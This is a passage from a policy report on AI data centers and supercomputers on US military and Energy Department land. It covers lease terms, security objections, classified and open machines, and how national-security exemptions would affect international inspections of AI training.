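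The Army's statements suggest otherwise, although most are older. In March it called the two selections "not yet final", and in April officials said they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. The spokesperson told Truthout that the Army must complete an environmental review before it signs any final lease. According to *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (Escobar, 2026), the Army expected in May to begin the Fort Bliss review almost immediately after signing a term sheet and to finish it before the end of 2026. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the parties agree on the full contract. A reporter could reasonably call a project with a chosen developer and a term sheet a real deal.

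Dugway still had no final agreement in early December. Banta (2026) reported in *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County* on December 6 that the county lists the project as conditional. The status of the Fort Bliss lease is less certain, because the review could have finished by then and made a lease possible. Without confirmation from the Army, it seems safer to treat that lease as unsigned too.

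### Nine more Army bases

In late November 2026 the Army offered land at nine sites, including two from the January offer, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg. The other seven are Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Tooele Army Depot in Utah and Sierra Army Depot in California. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

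Electricity is a larger part of this offer than of the January one. The Army prefers projects that combine a power plant with a data center. It will consider a power plant alone but not a data center alone, according to the notice described in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, instead of the 50 years the Army offered in January.

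Two of the nine bases, Blue Grass and Pine Bluff, have received international inspectors before. Both held chemical weapons, and inspectors monitored their destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Army ran those visits, and commanders at both bases had to make arrangements for the foreign inspectors. But the United States had agreed to eliminate those weapons, and inspecting computers it wants to keep using would be harder.

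### The four questions on a military base

The two models have the same kind of landlord and developer, and differ mainly in who uses the machines. Some other questions remain open because part of the Army's model is classified.

| Question | Air Force model | Army model at Fort Bliss and Dugway |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the land? | The federal government, through the Air Force | The federal government, through the Army |
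| Who owns the machines? | The private tenant, or possibly its customers | The developer, or possibly its customers; ownership on the classified side is unclear |
| Who operates them? | The private tenant | The developer; the Army might run classified machines itself |
| Who uses them? | Mainly commercial customers, with Air Force use possible under a separate agreement | Commercial customers and the Army, in shares still under negotiation |

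The Army's spokesperson described the data centers as entirely privately financed, built and operated. That may also be true of the classified side, since contractors with security clearances run a good deal of secret government computing. The Army could also install its own machines in space the developer provides. Under a treaty that required each owner to declare its accelerators, a company and the Army would then file separate declarations for the same campus.

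Neither Carlyle nor CyrusOne develops frontier models, so each would presumably rent its commercial capacity to other companies, as Brookfield may at Paducah. The Fort Bliss data center would be large enough for frontier training if a single AI developer rented most of its capacity.

### Objections to the base sites

Security specialists objected soon after the Air Force published its offer. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One that letting many people onto a base creates opportunities for espionage and even sabotage. She worried about access to nearby training exercises and test facilities, a particular concern at Edwards. The Air Force replied that it would take proper precautions to protect the base and its assets.

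Pettyjohn was talking about a private company's workers, but the same worry would apply to foreign inspectors, whose governments might be more interested in the aircraft than in the data center. However, inspectors would come in small numbers and under escort. The Air Force would also find it harder to call them an unacceptable risk if it had already let a commercial workforce in every day for years.

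At Fort Bliss, the concern is an attack from outside. Taylor has argued for building on bases because the military has to protect the servers. Data centers have already become wartime targets. Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March, according to a Guardian report cited in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026). But the proposed Fort Bliss site is next to the base's outer fence and close to homes, and Army representatives told Escobar that they had not completed anti-terrorism and force protection assessments. She asked for a classified briefing on the risks and urged the Army to consider a site farther from homes. Army representatives had suggested that locations deeper inside the base could interfere with training and testing. A site at the edge of the base would be better for international inspections,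 because inspectors could reach the data center without crossing the training areas.

Pettyjohn also feared that the government might never regain control of the land. The Army's January notice addresses the legal side of this concern by requiring tenants to restore the land before the lease expires. But after 50 years, a base might rely on the tenant's power plant and the Army on the tenant's computers, and both could be practical reasons to renew the lease.

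Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen told Truthout that he feared a "huge public subsidy" to the developers if they got the land for much less than other data center operators pay. The Army's spokesperson said taxpayers would benefit because the developers would take on the financial risk and the Army would receive computing without paying cash for it.

Neighbors have mostly objected to the effects on water, power and air. Ralph Carrasco, who lives near the Fort Bliss site, told In These Times that the Army was burdening civilian communities without any real benefit to them. The Skull Valley Band fears that the Dugway project would deplete or contaminate its only source of water. Army officials have said that the Fort Bliss data center will be "water neutral". The Dugway project's water and power systems will limit the strain on public utilities, according to an Army fact sheet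 quoted by KSL. Nieberg found that one parcel at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses. The Army asked bidders to plan for local outreach and assess possible opposition.

Sarah Lazare adds in her In These Times article that the public can find it difficult or impossible to enter a military base, which makes a project there harder to oppose. Oliver, by contrast, told Defense One that the Army, unlike Meta or Google, is already part of the communities around its bases and will deal with them regularly. Fort Bliss held a public listening session on April 22, which DVIDS (2026), the military's media service, recorded. Escobar acknowledged the meeting in her letter a month later, but wrote that engagement could not replace transparency if the Army had already made its main decisions. She said details of the project's energy, water and infrastructure were still in flux or too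 preliminary for the Army to discuss.

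## Government supercomputers built with AI companies

The Energy Department is also acquiring AI computers for its own scientists. In October 2025 it announced six large ones at three national laboratories: Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, Solstice and Equinox at Argonne, near Chicago, and Mission and Vision at Los Alamos. These supercomputers are part of working laboratories and mainly serve government research, whereas companies on the leased campuses run their own businesses on government land. Companies build the six supercomputers, help pay for some, and can buy time on Lux.

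### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

Lux has more than 4,000 accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. They are in over 500 nodes, computers with eight accelerators each, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department had planned to deploy Lux in early 2026. Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place that November. Days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live.

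The laboratory gives half of Lux's time, 1.75 million node-hours a year, to the Genesis Mission, the department's program for AI in science, and reserves the other half for paying customers. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing and offer some to new public or private partners. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, enough to run about 320 accelerators continuously. Paid projects can be proprietary and last up to five years.

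The laboratory's offer does not rule out training a commercial AI model. If one customer bought the entire paid half for a year and ran the accelerators at 40% of their rated training speed, it could perform about 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, required companies to report training runs larger than that. A company could therefore do significant training on Lux, but a developer with its own campus would have little reason to.

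It is less clear who owns Lux. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes both sides investing in return for shared computing power. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reports that the companies are paying for the hardware and software of both Oak Ridge machines while the laboratory hosts them. That doesn't fit Discovery, which the department is buying through a traditional procurement. AMD (2025) puts the cost of the pair at $1 billion in private and public money but does not give the split. Whoever owns Lux, the laboratory's computing center operates it for the department, so an inspector would deal with a government contractor.

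HPE, a supercomputer manufacturer, will deliver Discovery in 2028 with AMD processors and accelerators. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), Discovery should be much faster than Frontier, the laboratory's current flagship. The document does not give a chip count. Discovery will join a user facility, where outside researchers can apply for computing time.

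Lux does not run classified work. Its security controls are the same as Frontier's and allow export-restricted software and data. The laboratory plans to add controls for data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. Under those rules, showing technical data to a foreign citizen can count as an export. Inspectors might therefore need a license to see some of the work on Lux, even though none of it is classified.

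### Solstice and Equinox at Argonne

Solstice is by far the largest of the machines with published chip counts. It will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, and Equinox will have 10,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Oracle, which rents out cloud computing, is the other main partner.

Both projects appear to be late. The department said in October 2025 that construction for Equinox would begin immediately, and NVIDIA (2025) expected the machine to be available in the first half of 2026. But in June 2026, an Argonne National Laboratory web page still described both systems as "in the planning stages", though the page may have been out of date. The page places both machines on the Argonne campus, with Equinox in the existing supercomputer building.

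The department has published less about the terms at Argonne than at Oak Ridge. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* refers to "shared computing power between government and industry" but does not specify the companies' share or how they may use it. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice. He thinks Equinox will be an Oracle "Dedicated Region", in which Oracle installs and manages its cloud equipment in a customer's building. If so, Oracle might own machines inside a federal laboratory and hold some of the records an inspector would want.

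Argonne says researchers will use the two systems to train "new frontier models" for open science. That would make Solstice relevant to an agreement on frontier training even if no company used it commercially. Nvidia lists security among Solstice's uses but doesn't mention classified work.

Oracle agreed to provide the department with other AI computing while it builds the two systems. If that capacity is in Oracle's own data centers, government research is running on private land and machines, the reverse of the arrangement at Portsmouth, where a commercial tenant uses government land. Argonne is also getting three systems, called Minerva, Janus and Tara, for inference and workforce training.

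### Mission and Vision at Los Alamos

Los Alamos is getting two supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Mission will run only classified work and replace Crossroads, a supercomputer that NNSA uses for weapons simulations. Vision, which will be open to unclassified projects, will have AI capabilities similar to Mission's, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

Vision's unclassified projects at the weapons laboratory will include national security and nuclear science as well as biomedical research and energy modeling. Several groups can use the machine at once, so these projects may run side by side.

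HPE is the prime contractor for both machines, and Nvidia supplies the processors and accelerators. The project depends on funding from Congress, which suggests it is an ordinary government purchase. The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention any computing time for either company's own business, or how many chips the machines will use.

Starlight, the first part of Mission, was due at Los Alamos in late 2026. It has only two racks, so it will add little capacity. The rest of Mission will follow in 2027 and 2028, along with Vision and a third system, Veritas, for the laboratory's own research program, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

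| Machine | Accelerators | Owner | Status | Work and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 (AMD) | Unclear; AMD and the department both invested | Live in November 2026 | Unclassified; half for the Genesis Mission, half for AMD and paying customers |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Not published (AMD) | Presumably the government | Due in 2028 | Science and AI; outside researchers can apply |
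| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 (Nvidia) | Unclear | Apparently still in planning in mid-2026 | Open science; industry's share not published |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 (Nvidia) | Unclear | Apparently still in planning in mid-2026 | Open science; industry's share not published |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Not published (Nvidia) | Presumably the government | First part due in late 2026, the rest in 2027 and 2028 | Classified only |
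| Vision, Los Alamos | Not published (Nvidia) | Presumably the government | Due in 2027 and 2028 | Unclassified, including some national-security research |

### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Its goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The Energy Department leads the mission and is linking the supercomputers, data and experimental equipment of all seventeen national laboratories into one system. Companies and universities take part through a consortium. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* lists Lux, Discovery and a shared computing service called the American Science Cloud among the core systems.

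Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, put the Genesis Mission's initial funding at $5 billion in July 2026. By October the program had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, has disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other research.

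Trump's founding order requires the shared platform to meet applicable classification and cybersecurity rules. The department must vet companies and other outside collaborators before giving them access, and they must follow classification, privacy and export-control rules. The order therefore leaves room for both open and secret work. The program includes Lux, which has paying customers, and NNSA (2026) also presents the Mission supercomputer, which will do only classified work, as an example of the partnerships the program calls for. A treaty clause that covered or exempted "the Genesis Mission" as a whole would treat these two machines alike.

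A laboratory's usual role is also a poor guide to whether an inspector would find civilian or military work there. Los Alamos and Sandia, both weapons laboratories, lead 13 Genesis projects in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, as Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*. An open laboratory could hold export-controlled military data.

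### How the machines compare with the leased campuses

Even Solstice is small next to the leased campuses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers* gives its power as 200 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per accelerator. Solstice would draw about a fifth as much power as Colossus 2, a fortieth as much as the planned Portsmouth campus, and less than half as much as an average Portsmouth building. At the same rate per accelerator, Equinox would draw about 20 megawatts and Lux about 8, which is a thousandth of the power planned for Portsmouth.

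Of these three, only Solstice would exceed the 100-megawatt threshold in Trump's permitting order. A treaty with the same threshold would probably not cover most government supercomputers, although Discovery, Mission and Vision could be larger than their predecessors. Solstice would be powerful enough for large training runs. If its accelerators were about as fast as those in Lux and ran at the same 40% of their rated speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about six days.

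A threshold based on arithmetic operations would have to specify their precision. Lux can perform 20 quintillion operations a second with the 8-bit numbers common in AI training, but only about 0.3 quintillion with the 64-bit numbers that physical simulations often need. The Top500 ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, so a machine's rank is a poor guide to how quickly it could train an AI model.

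### Machines that move between open and classified work

Weapons laboratories often build similar but separate machines for classified and unclassified work. Lawrence Livermore has El Capitan for weapons work and a smaller, unclassified "sister" machine, Tuolumne, made from identical components, according to Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list* (2024). Mission, which is classified, and Vision, which is not, follow a similar pattern. Inspectors could learn a good deal about Mission's hardware by examining Vision, without access to classified information.

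But one machine can also do open and classified work at different times. Before Livermore moved El Capitan to a classified network in 2025, scientists used it for open research, including work on a system to forecast tsunamis. The accelerators and the building stayed the same, but the laboratory could have shown a foreign visitor far more before the move. Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network the same year, after OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on it for scientists at the three weapons laboratories.

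El Capitan and Venado each moved in one direction, from unclassified to classified work. Red Storm, which Cray built for Sandia in the 2000s, could move back and forth because banks of switches let its operators connect a large part of the machine to either the classified or the unclassified side. Returning to unclassified work is harder on a machine without such switches, because staff must first wipe or remove any storage that has held classified data. The announcements for the six new machines mention no plans to alternate between the two, and there would be less need for that with Mission and Vision.

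Inspectors' main difficulty would be the time a machine spent on the classified side. Supercomputers normally log who ran each job, how many nodes it used and how long it took. Inspectors could search the log for a large training run, but the entries from a classified period would probably be secret too. In one month on the classified side, a machine as large as Solstice could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations. A treaty's wording would determine whether some weapons work exempted the whole machine, but even without an exemption the inspectors would have a gap in their evidence.

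If open and classified machines shared a building, with the same power supply and cooling, a meter outside would show only their combined consumption. Inspectors could check that total against a declaration, but they couldn't tell how much the classified machines used unless the laboratory metered each hall separately.

A laboratory can also move an AI model between supercomputers without moving the machines. NVIDIA describes Vision as a place where scientists can train models and test methods "before moving into higher-consequence work". A laboratory could train a model on Vision, copy it to Mission and continue training it there on classified data. Inspectors with full access to Vision could check the first stage of training but could not follow the second.

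## What the leases let the government see and control

At its own laboratories, the Energy Department can get a supercomputer's records from the contractor that runs it. On leased land, a private company holds the data center's records, and the government's access to them depends largely on the lease. Hogan Lovells reported that in Idaho the department planned to choose applicants before negotiating leases. Published solicitations therefore show what the government initially asked for, and a signed lease could give it more or less.

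One of the most detailed documents is the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offered the two parcels at Oak Ridge. It has not led to a lease, because the department turned down the proposals it received, but it is still a useful guide to what the department wants from a private tenant.

### Two leasing laws

The Energy Department leases land under section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress wrote for the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department. The subsection lets the department "sell, lease, grant, and dispose of" property but does not itself set a rent, a maximum term or any conditions on the tenant's business.

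The same section provides for inspections only of nuclear research and activities that need a nuclear license. An ordinary data center involves neither, so the department has to write its right of entry into the lease. If the tenant built a licensed reactor to power the data center, federal nuclear inspectors could visit the campus, but their authority would cover only the reactor, not the accelerators.

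Military leases have more conditions. Section 2667 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the law behind enhanced use leases, limits leases to five years unless the secretary of the military department decides that a longer one would promote national defense or the public interest. The Air Force has offered leases of up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*.

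The secretary must also keep the right to revoke the lease at any time, unless omitting that right would serve the same purposes. The right would give the Army strong control over a tenant. But lenders are unlikely to put billions of dollars into buildings on land that the Army could take back at will, so developers will presumably ask the secretary to omit it.

The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include repairs, new buildings, electricity and other services related to activities on the leased land. Computing from a data center seems to count as such a service, and the Army is relying on payment in kind for its share at Fort Bliss.

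The statute also bars a lease from committing a military department to pay more than $500,000 a year, which limits how much computing the department can buy through the lease itself. At $2 per accelerator-hour, that amount would rent about 28 accelerators around the clock. If the Army wanted much more computing than its land was worth, it would need a separate contract.

In 2011 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that in some cases it was unclear how the armed services had ensured that they received market value for their enhanced use leases. The services also generally lacked records showing how they had dealt with conditions in the statute. They may keep better records now, but payment in computing time is harder to value than cash because the price of an hour on a given chip tends to fall as newer chips arrive.

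Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested a similar exchange in April 2025 while visiting the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. The Colorado Sun reported that a data center company could pay with both rent and computing for the laboratory. The Oak Ridge solicitation invited bidders to discuss such offers, but their projects had to be viable without any government business. The department needs either legal authority to accept computing as rent or a separate contract.

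A bidder that wanted a federal energy loan had a reason to avoid paying rent in computing. The loan program generally can't support a project that receives certain other federal help, but a project on federal land is exempt from this rule if the tenant pays the full market rent entirely in cash.

### What a landlord can inspect

At Oak Ridge, the government kept the right to enter at reasonable hours, or at any hour in an emergency, for any purpose consistent with the tenant's permitted use of the land. The tenant would have to put up a fence if the government considered one necessary, but the fence could not keep officials out in an emergency. Army leases also provide inspection rights, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026).

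Landlords use such rights to protect their property and to check that tenants are following the lease. An official could see whether the tenant had built an extra building, contaminated the soil, blocked a patrol road or stored fuel unsafely. Inside a data hall, the official could probably count the racks and estimate the number of accelerators.

Nothing in the Oak Ridge clause entitles officials who enter the building to log in to the computers, copy the records of past jobs or examine a model. The tenant owns the machines, and its customers may own the data. If officials interrupted a training run to check something, the tenant could argue that they were interfering with the use the lease permits.

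The department would know more from the tenant's original proposal. Bidders had to describe who would use the data center and how, including any use by the federal government. They also had to explain how they would handle training or inference and how often they would update their computing equipment. The update schedule would be especially useful for a treaty that counted accelerators. However, the tenant might be doing something quite different from its proposal ten years later.

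Each bidder had to propose a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department would then review and monitor security throughout the lease, and could demand changes or end the lease if it could not reduce a serious risk. A thorough cyber review might reveal a good deal about the networks and who could reach them. But its purpose would be to keep intruders out, and a reviewer could do that without learning which models the tenant was training.

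The department has more control over the choice of tenant and the use of the land than over the computing. The tenant may use the land only for purposes the lease expressly permits, so the department could in principle allow inference but forbid frontier training, or allow training only if the tenant kept certain records. The tenant also needs the department's written approval for any sublease, which the department can refuse for "any justifiable reason". If the Portsmouth lease has the same clause, OpenAI's lease from SB Energy would need the department's approval.

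Ending the lease is the strongest sanction. Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a summary on a website that tracks federal solicitations, lists a national emergency and a change in the laboratory's mission among the grounds for termination in the draft lease for the parcel near Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The draft's wording may be narrower than the summary's. Termination would be a poor way to obtain a log if the government wanted the data center to keep running.

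The government can see more when it buys computing than when it rents out land. Doran and colleagues explain that federal purchasing contracts typically include audit rights, rules on handling data and a duty to report security incidents. At Fort Bliss, the Army might have such rights over the machines it used, but only a landlord's rights over Carlyle's commercial halls next door. Companies also risk fraud penalties and exclusion from future contracts if they give the government false information under a federal agreement. That risk could make their figures on power or equipment more credible in a declaration.

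### Foreign owners and foreign visitors

The rules on foreign involvement are much more detailed than the rules on computing. Bidders at Oak Ridge had to be organized under American law, be majority American-owned and controlled, and have a place of business in the United States. The Energy Department also barred "entities of concern", which include companies on the Commerce Department's export blacklist and on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Bidders had to disclose the foreign connections of every participant and report any change within 15 business days.

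The department does not seem to have applied the Oak Ridge ownership rule everywhere. SB Energy, the Portsmouth developer, is Japanese-owned and would apparently have failed it. Either the department used a different rule at Portsmouth, or the affiliate leasing the land has a different ownership structure.

One of the clauses that the department might add to an Oak Ridge lease would require the tenant to give advance notice if any entity from a "foreign country of concern" was going to have physical or remote access to the project's equipment. American law generally uses that term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so a Chinese inspection team would seem to trigger the clause. It is less clear whether the clause would apply to a Chinese citizen who came as an employee of an international agency.

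The department could respond to a tenant's notice by demanding safeguards or terminating the lease, even though giving notice is different from getting permission. The lease also prohibited activities that "adversely affect site security". An official who opposed a foreign visit could cite that prohibition even if the tenant welcomed the visitors.

Neither Oak Ridge parcel has special access restrictions. One is near the laboratory but outside its fence, although some adjacent land and patrol roads are off limits. The other shares roads with its neighbors and borders a museum that receives visitors every day. An inspector could reach either parcel without entering a secure area, so the main obstacles would be the rules on foreign access to the equipment.

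### The lease terms in President Biden's order

President Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), would have given the government a closer view of the computing. It instructed the Defense and Energy Departments to ask each applicant for a plan of the "frontier AI training work to occur at the site once operational". Applicants would also have proposed security measures, including rules on which people and materials could enter.

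The two departments were then to put several terms into their leases or contracts:

- The companies would follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These would protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as well as buildings and equipment.
- They would report who had invested in the data center and in the models running there. They would also have to limit the role of any investor to whom the government objected on security grounds.
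- They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body in the Commerce Department that tested advanced models. It would cover research and evaluations on any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site".
- They would offer the government access to models developed on the site for national-security uses, on terms no worse than market rates.

The words "run, or stored" made the evaluation term broad. If a company trained a model at a private campus and then ran it at a federal site to answer customers' questions, the agreement would have covered that model. It would also have covered a model that the company kept for internal use.

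Even so, the order did not create an inspection system. The agreement with the institute was to be a memorandum of understanding on "collaborative research and evaluations", which depends heavily on the company's cooperation. The departments had to impose the terms only as far as they judged them consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. Evaluators can also test what a finished model can do without learning how much computing went into it. None of the four terms gave a foreign evaluator a role.

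Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the Energy Department had opened its first competition for leases. Biden's timetable called for solicitations by the end of March, but in April the department only asked companies for information. No data center lease on the department's land therefore seems to have included the order's terms. Some of those terms have counterparts in the Oak Ridge solicitation, which the department issued two months after the revocation.

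| Term in Biden's order | Closest term in the Oak Ridge solicitation |
|---|---|
| Plan of the frontier training to be done on site | Description of who would use the data center and how, and of the approach to training or inference |
| Security standards that cover model weights | Security plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, without specific mention of model weights |
| Disclosure of investors and limits on some of them | Disclosure of foreign connections and of the legal entities funding the project; power to exclude participants |
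| Agreement on model evaluations by the AI Safety Institute | None in the general lease requirements or the list of possible clauses |
| Government access to models | Optional offers of computing or other collaboration |

Investor disclosure survived most fully, and the department added much detail on foreign ownership, debt and company directors. The training plan survived in a much weaker form, since a bidder could describe its approach to training without identifying any models. The department could still negotiate stronger terms in an individual lease.

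### Federal enclaves and state law

A state's authority to regulate or inspect a data center depends partly on whether the site is a federal enclave. The Constitution gives Congress exclusive legislative power over land that the federal government acquires with the state legislature's consent. State laws that were in force when the state gave up its authority generally continue to apply there, as federal law, unless they conflict with federal rules. Later state laws generally don't apply unless Congress allows them or the state reserved the power to make them.

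States keep their ordinary authority over private people and companies on much federal land, as long as they don't interfere with federal functions, because federal ownership alone does not create an enclave. The government may also have acquired a large base's land in stages, under different arrangements, so two parcels inside the same fence can have different legal status.

If Carlyle's parcel at Fort Bliss is in an enclave, a Texas building code or AI law passed in the 2020s would not normally apply there on its own. But the Army requires tenants to comply with applicable federal, state and local laws, according to Doran and colleagues, so a state law could still bind Carlyle through the lease. Carlyle might argue that a law with no force in an enclave is not "applicable". The Army could prevent that argument by naming the laws it means.

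The enclave question would matter little for workplace safety at Fort Bliss, because Texas already leaves most such regulation of private employers to the federal government. It could matter more for building rules. The leasing statute lets tenants on military land build to commercial standards, with protection against attack suited to the location, and the Army would probably want to make the final decision on that protection.

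The department treated zoning differently on its two Oak Ridge parcels. Local zoning doesn't bind the federal land near the laboratory, although the department promised to coordinate with local authorities. At the former K-25 plant, which is surrounded by non-federal land, it expected tenants to stay consistent with the city's industrial zoning. Tenants on both parcels had to follow applicable state and local laws, including building codes, and at least some construction would need approval from Tennessee's environmental agency. These terms don't settle whether either parcel is an enclave, but they would make the answer matter less for building and environmental rules.

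State AI laws often regulate the company that develops a model rather than the place where it trains. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and would probably still have to comply if it trained its models in a federal enclave in another state. An enclave would offer more protection from a state law that regulated the machines themselves, such as a requirement that every large data center report its accelerators.

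Enclave status limits the state government's power over a site, but it would not keep out international inspectors in the same way, because a treaty is a federal commitment. If the United States had agreed to an inspection, enclave status might make it slightly simpler, since the state would have less say.

### Pre-release access to models

The federal government has since found a way to examine frontier models without involving the agencies that lease out the land. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions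 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order and what followed.

The framework applies to developers and their models, wherever the computers are. OpenAI would be in the same position whether it trained a model at Portsmouth or on private land in Texas. Moving the model from Portsmouth to another campus just before release would not change the government's access. A landlord such as SB Energy, which doesn't develop frontier models, would have nothing to submit.

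Biden's lease terms would have covered an unreleased model that stayed on federal land, but not a model that had never been there. The June framework has the opposite gap because it is built around release. A developer could train a powerful model for its own use and might never reach the point at which the government expected access.

Access to a model also cannot replace access to a site. Testers can find out whether a finished model helps with cyberattacks, for instance, but an inspector checking a limit on training would need to know how much computing the developer had used and whether it had trained other models. Most of the evidence for that is in the data center's logs and power records.

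### Consent to foreign inspectors

In a lease, the tenant could agree in advance to admit any international inspectors whom the United States had agreed to receive, show them specified records and require its customers to do the same. This consent would help with an inspection and reduce the risk of a court fight over whether the government could search private property without a warrant. The general requirements for the Oak Ridge leases include no such term.

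An inspection clause would be easiest to add before the parties sign a lease. The Energy Department may still be able to add one at Savannah River, and at Portsmouth and Paducah if those leases remain unfinished. The Army is taking proposals for nine more bases until January 2027. Once a lease is in force, the government would probably have to negotiate an amendment, offer the tenant something in return or ask Congress for a new law.

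The existing clauses are a weak basis for international inspections. The right of entry at Oak Ridge belongs to the government and its "agents and employees", and a tenant could fairly object that an international inspector is neither. Another possible clause would require the tenant to make reasonable changes to accommodate new Energy Department programs. It could be stretched to cover a treaty inspection, but it is meant to stop the tenant from interfering with the department's work.

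A lease could require the tenant to admit foreign inspectors, but other countries would have a right to inspect only under an international agreement. The Constitution gives the federal government the power to make treaties, and neither a state nor a company can make that commitment for it. OpenAI or Carlyle could invite foreign experts to visit, subject to export controls and the landlord's security rules, but the invitation would not give any other country a right to inspect.

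## What national-security exemptions attach to

If the United States accepted international inspections of AI data centers, it would almost certainly insist on a national-security exemption. The wording would determine how many of the leased campuses it covered. An exemption can attach to any of four things:

- A place. The exemption covers a piece of land or a building and everything in it, whoever owns or uses the contents.
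- An owner. It covers whatever a particular body owns, such as the Defense Department, wherever the property is.
- An activity. It covers a kind of work, such as designing warheads, wherever the work happens and whoever does it.
- Information. It covers particular facts, documents or data. Inspectors may enter the room, but the host may keep those things from them.

At a warhead factory, all four kinds of exemption usually give the same result, because the government owns the guarded site and its contractors do secret work and keep secret papers there. The results can differ at a private data center on a military base. Suppose Carlyle completes its campus at Fort Bliss and rents a hall to a company that runs a public chatbot. An exemption for military bases would keep inspectors out of the hall, but an exemption for military work would not. The effect of an exemption for government property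 would depend on which property counted, because the Army owns the land but Carlyle or its customer probably owns the machines. An exemption for secret information would let inspectors in, although the Army could hide information such as guard schedules.

If the Army rented accelerators for targeting software in a commercial data center off base, an exemption for military work or secret information would cover this work, but an exemption for bases or government property would not.

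Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a place-based exemption applies, because a base has a boundary on a map. But a government could abuse it by leasing part of a base to an AI developer to shelter commercial frontier training from inspection. An activity-based exemption avoids that problem, but inspectors would have to rely on the host's account of what a data hall was computing, which is what they had come to check.

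### The US Additional Protocol

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of their peaceful nuclear work. The United States, one of five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, has no such duty. It accepts inspections voluntarily under a 1977 safeguards agreement and a 1998 supplement, the Additional Protocol, which widened what the country declares and where inspectors can go. Neither agreement covers computing, so neither would grant or deny inspectors access to a data center. But American negotiators would probably start from the wording of these agreements if they had to draft an exemption for AI.

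In the preamble to the 1977 agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the United States offered to open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), Article 1.b of the Additional Protocol lets the United States exclude the Protocol's application wherever the IAEA would otherwise gain access to activities of direct national security significance or to "locations or information associated with such activities". Because the exemption depends on the activity and the clause does not mention ownership, it can cover a company's building and leave out a government one.

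The exemption is limited to activities with "direct" national-security significance, but it also covers locations "associated" with them. Simulating a warhead clearly has direct significance, whereas running a commercial chatbot on land rented from a base probably has only indirect significance. But if the chatbot's data hall shares a wall with a classified one, an official could call it an associated location. In 2004 the committee saw the government's detailed principles for applying the exemption only in a classified study, so other countries had little way of knowing what it covered.

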